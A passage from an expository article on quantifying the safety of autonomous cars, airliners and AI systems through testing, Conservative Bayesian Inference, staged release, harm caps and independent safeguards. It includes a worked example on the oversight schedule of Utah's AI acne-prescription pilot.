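The braking example shows how a test can miss a failure mode outside the targeted region. Suppose the car also crashes whenever it follows a lorry carrying traffic lights, which happens once in 500,000 encounters and raises its true crash rate from one to three in a million. The 10,000 ordinary encounters in the test have only a 2% chance of including such a lorry, so the tester will usually estimate one in a million. If a lorry does appear, the estimate jumps to about 100 in a million, because ordinary encounters make up only half of the test and the crash is therefore given double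 weight. The estimates would average three in a million over many repeated tests, but almost any single test would produce a wrong one.

If a simulator's designers never thought of a certain kind of lorry, no number of runs will reveal failures involving it. DNV therefore makes its guarantee conditional on a realistic simulator and the right operating conditions. Zhao and colleagues noted in 2025 that engineers still lacked rigorous methods for measuring the risk from a simulator's shortcomings.

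### Using evidence from before the test

A tester who considers all failure rates equally likely gives a system only an even chance of repeating its failure-free run. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, derived this by averaging over every possible failure rate λ. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is

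∫ e^(−λ(t₀+t)) dλ / ∫ e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t).

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that confidence in extreme reliability must come mostly from strong beliefs held before testing, and that those beliefs need a scientific basis.

*Conservative Bayesian Inference* is a way to use such beliefs without overstating them. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to self-driving cars. The assessor specifies a probability θ that the car's failure rate is no higher than an engineering target ε. The method then assumes whatever is least favourable to the car about everything the assessor has left open. If the test produces no failures, the worst case is that a good car only just meets the target, and a bad one is only just above the limit p that the test is meant to demonstrate. After n failure-free miles, the probability that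 the failure rate is within the limit is at least

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1−θ)e^(−pn)].

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for n gives

n = [ln 19 − ln(θ/(1−θ))] / (p − ε).

In their main example, p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε is a hundredth of that. The RAND calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. The table gives their results for prior confidence of 10% and 90%, and the other rows are calculated from the formula.

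| Confidence in the target before the test | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts with even odds that the car meets the target saves almost no testing, because ln 19 is 2.94, close to the 3 in the zero-failure rule. If the assessor starts with 90% confidence, the 69 million miles only raise the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, so most of the assurance comes from the assessor's prior confidence.

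The prior therefore needs evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a stop, because engineers can verify it more thoroughly than a neural network. The assessor would ask what fraction of similar systems, verified the same way, had no safety faults. Simulation without failures could add to this confidence.

That standard is hard to meet. By a formula in Littlewood and Strigini's paper, someone who starts with no opinion about a development method would expect its next product to succeed with probability (n+1)/(n+2) after n successes and no failures. Reaching 90% takes eight successes, and here each one would be a system already shown to be about a hundred times safer than a human driver. Careful verification has also failed badly. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and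 Strigini, 2022) gives the example of the first Ariane 5 rocket, whose control system was certain to destroy it.

Even a small chance that a system is very unreliable can account for most of its risk. Strigini (2025) imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident at most once in 10 million flights, but the other 10% have one every 100 flights. A passenger on a new model then has about a one in 1,000 chance of an accident on each flight, and nearly all of that risk comes from the 10%.

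A death during the test can reverse the saving. In the 69-million-mile case, one death raises the requirement to about 1.56 billion miles, compared with 435 million under the usual bound for one failure. This happens because the least favourable assumption is now that the assessor's 90% referred to an almost perfect car, which would hardly ever have a fatal crash.

The method also lets assessors reuse earlier evidence after a software change instead of starting again. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs to drive another 19 million miles. With 80% confidence, it needs to drive about 170 million. Evidence may also carry over only in part when a system moves to new surroundings. In an example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000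 failure-free scenarios in one setting replaced only about 120 in another.

Poor records can undermine the calculation. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) considered a monitor that decides when a car must intervene, and that can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a real danger. They showed that if the log records only that the monitor failed, not how, even an assessor who tries to be cautious may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

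### Releasing in stages

An operator can gather evidence of safety in stages, rather than proving a lifetime of safety before the first day of use. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes this argument for airliners. A new model may make only about 1,000 test flights, while the Airbus A320 family had flown more than 62 million times. But the new model initially needs only enough evidence for its first six months in a small fleet, and those months then provide evidence for the next six.

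For someone with no prior opinion about the failure rate, Littlewood and Strigini's formula puts the chance of getting through the next t uses without a failure at t₀/(t₀ + t), where t₀ is the number of failure-free uses so far. Keeping that chance at 95% or higher in each stage of a rollout limits t to t₀/19, or about 5% of all use so far. Growing from 1,000 uses to a million would take 135 stages, and the chance of completing them all without a failure would be one in 1,000.

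Prior confidence allows much faster growth. Bishop and colleagues start from a probability P that the system has no dangerous fault at all. If it does have one, with failure rate q, the chance that t further uses pass safely after T safe ones is

[P + (1−P)e^(−q(T+t))] / [P + (1−P)e^(−qT)].

A fault with a high failure rate q would probably have caused a failure already, and one with a very low rate probably won't cause one during the next stage. The worst value of q is in between, and at that value the result depends only on P and the ratio t/T. The table shows how large the next stage can be for a 95% chance of no failure.

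| Prior confidence that there is no dangerous fault | Next stage, as a multiple of all past use |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 72% | 0.5 |
| 82% | 1 |
| 90% | 3 |
| 93% | 10 |

At 90% initial confidence, total use can quadruple at each stage, so five stages take it from 1,000 uses to just over a million. The chance of a failure during those five stages is at most 10%, which is the assessor's initial doubt. Growth is slower when measured in calendar time, because a larger fleet uses up its allowance sooner. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, a multiple of 3 means that a year of safe operation supports only one more year, because the fleet gets three times as much use in the second year as in the first.

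A single failure invalidates this argument because it proves that the system has a fault. Even a car that just meets a limit of one accident per 100 million kilometres has about a 10% chance of an accident in its first 10 million. The method therefore suits systems that should never fail, such as a driverless truck in a closed mine, and the first months of operation for other systems.

Staged release also works only if the operator notices failures promptly. If monitoring catches half of them, n uses without a recorded failure bound the failure rate at 6/n instead of 3/n. A system with 10,000 uses a day and a failure rate of one in 10,000 fails about once a day. An operator who notices within a day can withdraw it after one or two failures, but one who takes two months will have had about 60. Each stage should therefore last longer than the harm takes to appear. The operator also needs a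 working older version to return to, though going back to it can't undo a payment already spent or a medicine already taken.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that oversight loosens in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. The table shows what an error-free record would demonstrate with 95% confidence, assuming one decision per patient and a weekly sample of 20.

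| Point in the pilot | Decisions reviewed | Error rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| After 100 patients | 100 | 3% |
| After 500 patients | 500 | 0.6% |
| After a further year of samples | 1,540 | 0.19% |

These limits assume that the physicians recognise every error and that the software stays the same. At this pace, it would take another 28 years to show that the error rate is below one in 10,000. The weekly sample is more useful for catching a sudden rise in errors. If an update made 5% of prescriptions wrong, a sample of 20 would have a 64% chance of including at least one error. If it made 1% wrong, the chance would be only 18%.

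The second stage is four times as long as the first. Someone with no prior opinion would give the AI a 20% chance of making 400 further decisions without an error. Under Bishop and colleagues' method, raising that to 95% would require about 91% confidence beforehand that the AI never makes errors. Utah can reasonably accept weaker evidence because the AI may choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, but the same record would be poor grounds for letting it prescribe opioids.

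### Limiting what a failure can do

Capping harm reduces both the risk and the testing needed to measure it. If losses have a harm tail index b of 0.8 and the largest possible loss is a million times the smallest, a tester would need about 1.8 million failures to measure the average loss to within 10%. If the company caps each loss at 1,000 times the smallest, the average drops from 75 to 16 times the smallest, and about 9,700 failures are enough. A bank could cap losses by limiting the size of each payment an AI agent makes. It would also need to limit total payments per day, because one fault could trigger thousands of small payments at once.

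An independent safeguard can reduce the number of trials further. Littlewood and Strigini describe guidelines for the UK nuclear industry under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so designers had to make the plant safe with separate protection. Suppose software fails once in 10,000 demands, a backup fails once in 1,000, and their failures are independent. Both then fail together once in 10 million demands. Testing the two separately takes about 33,000 failure-free trials, while testing the pair as a unit would take 30 million.

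But independence is a strong assumption. In experiments, combining separately written programs helped much less than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are difficult for every program. If the backup fails on a tenth of the demands where the software fails, the pair fails once in 100,000 demands, 100 times the calculated rate.

Restricting the conditions in which a system is used removes failure modes before anyone has found them. If 90% of the 100,000 kinds of surprise in Koopman's pessimistic example arise only on freeways or at night, a car that avoids both encounters a tenth as many surprises. The restriction fails if the car can't tell when it has left the permitted conditions, for example when heavy rain begins halfway through a trip.

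Restricted surroundings can also justify a looser limit on the failure rate. For industrial or farm vehicles, Zhao and colleagues consider a limit of one failure per 1,000 miles. If testers start out 90% confident that a vehicle fails no more than once per 10,000 miles, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough to support the looser limit, compared with about 3,000 under the zero-failure rule.

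The table compares the methods, using the examples above.

| Method | Main assumption | Saving | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated simulation | The simulator is realistic and the dangerous region is known | 20,000 encounters instead of 100 million | Failure modes outside that region or missing from the simulator |
| Conservative Bayesian Inference | The earlier evidence justifies the prior | 69 million miles instead of 275 million | Mistakes in the earlier evidence |
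| Staged release | Monitoring catches failures before use grows | Use can begin before the full demonstration | Hidden or delayed harm |
| Cap on harm | The cap holds when the system fails | 9,700 failures instead of 1.8 million to measure average harm | Many failures at once |
| Independent safeguard | The two parts rarely fail together | 33,000 trials instead of 30 million | Situations that are difficult for both |
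| Narrower use | The system stays within its limits | Nine-tenths of surprises removed without testing | Unnoticed departures from those limits |

These savings don't simply multiply, because several methods may rely on the same evidence. If a company's 90% confidence in its car comes from simulation, a hazard missing from the simulator undermines both the simulated crash rate and the case for driving only 69 million miles. A lower top speed would still make a crash from that hazard less severe, even if nobody had foreseen the hazard.
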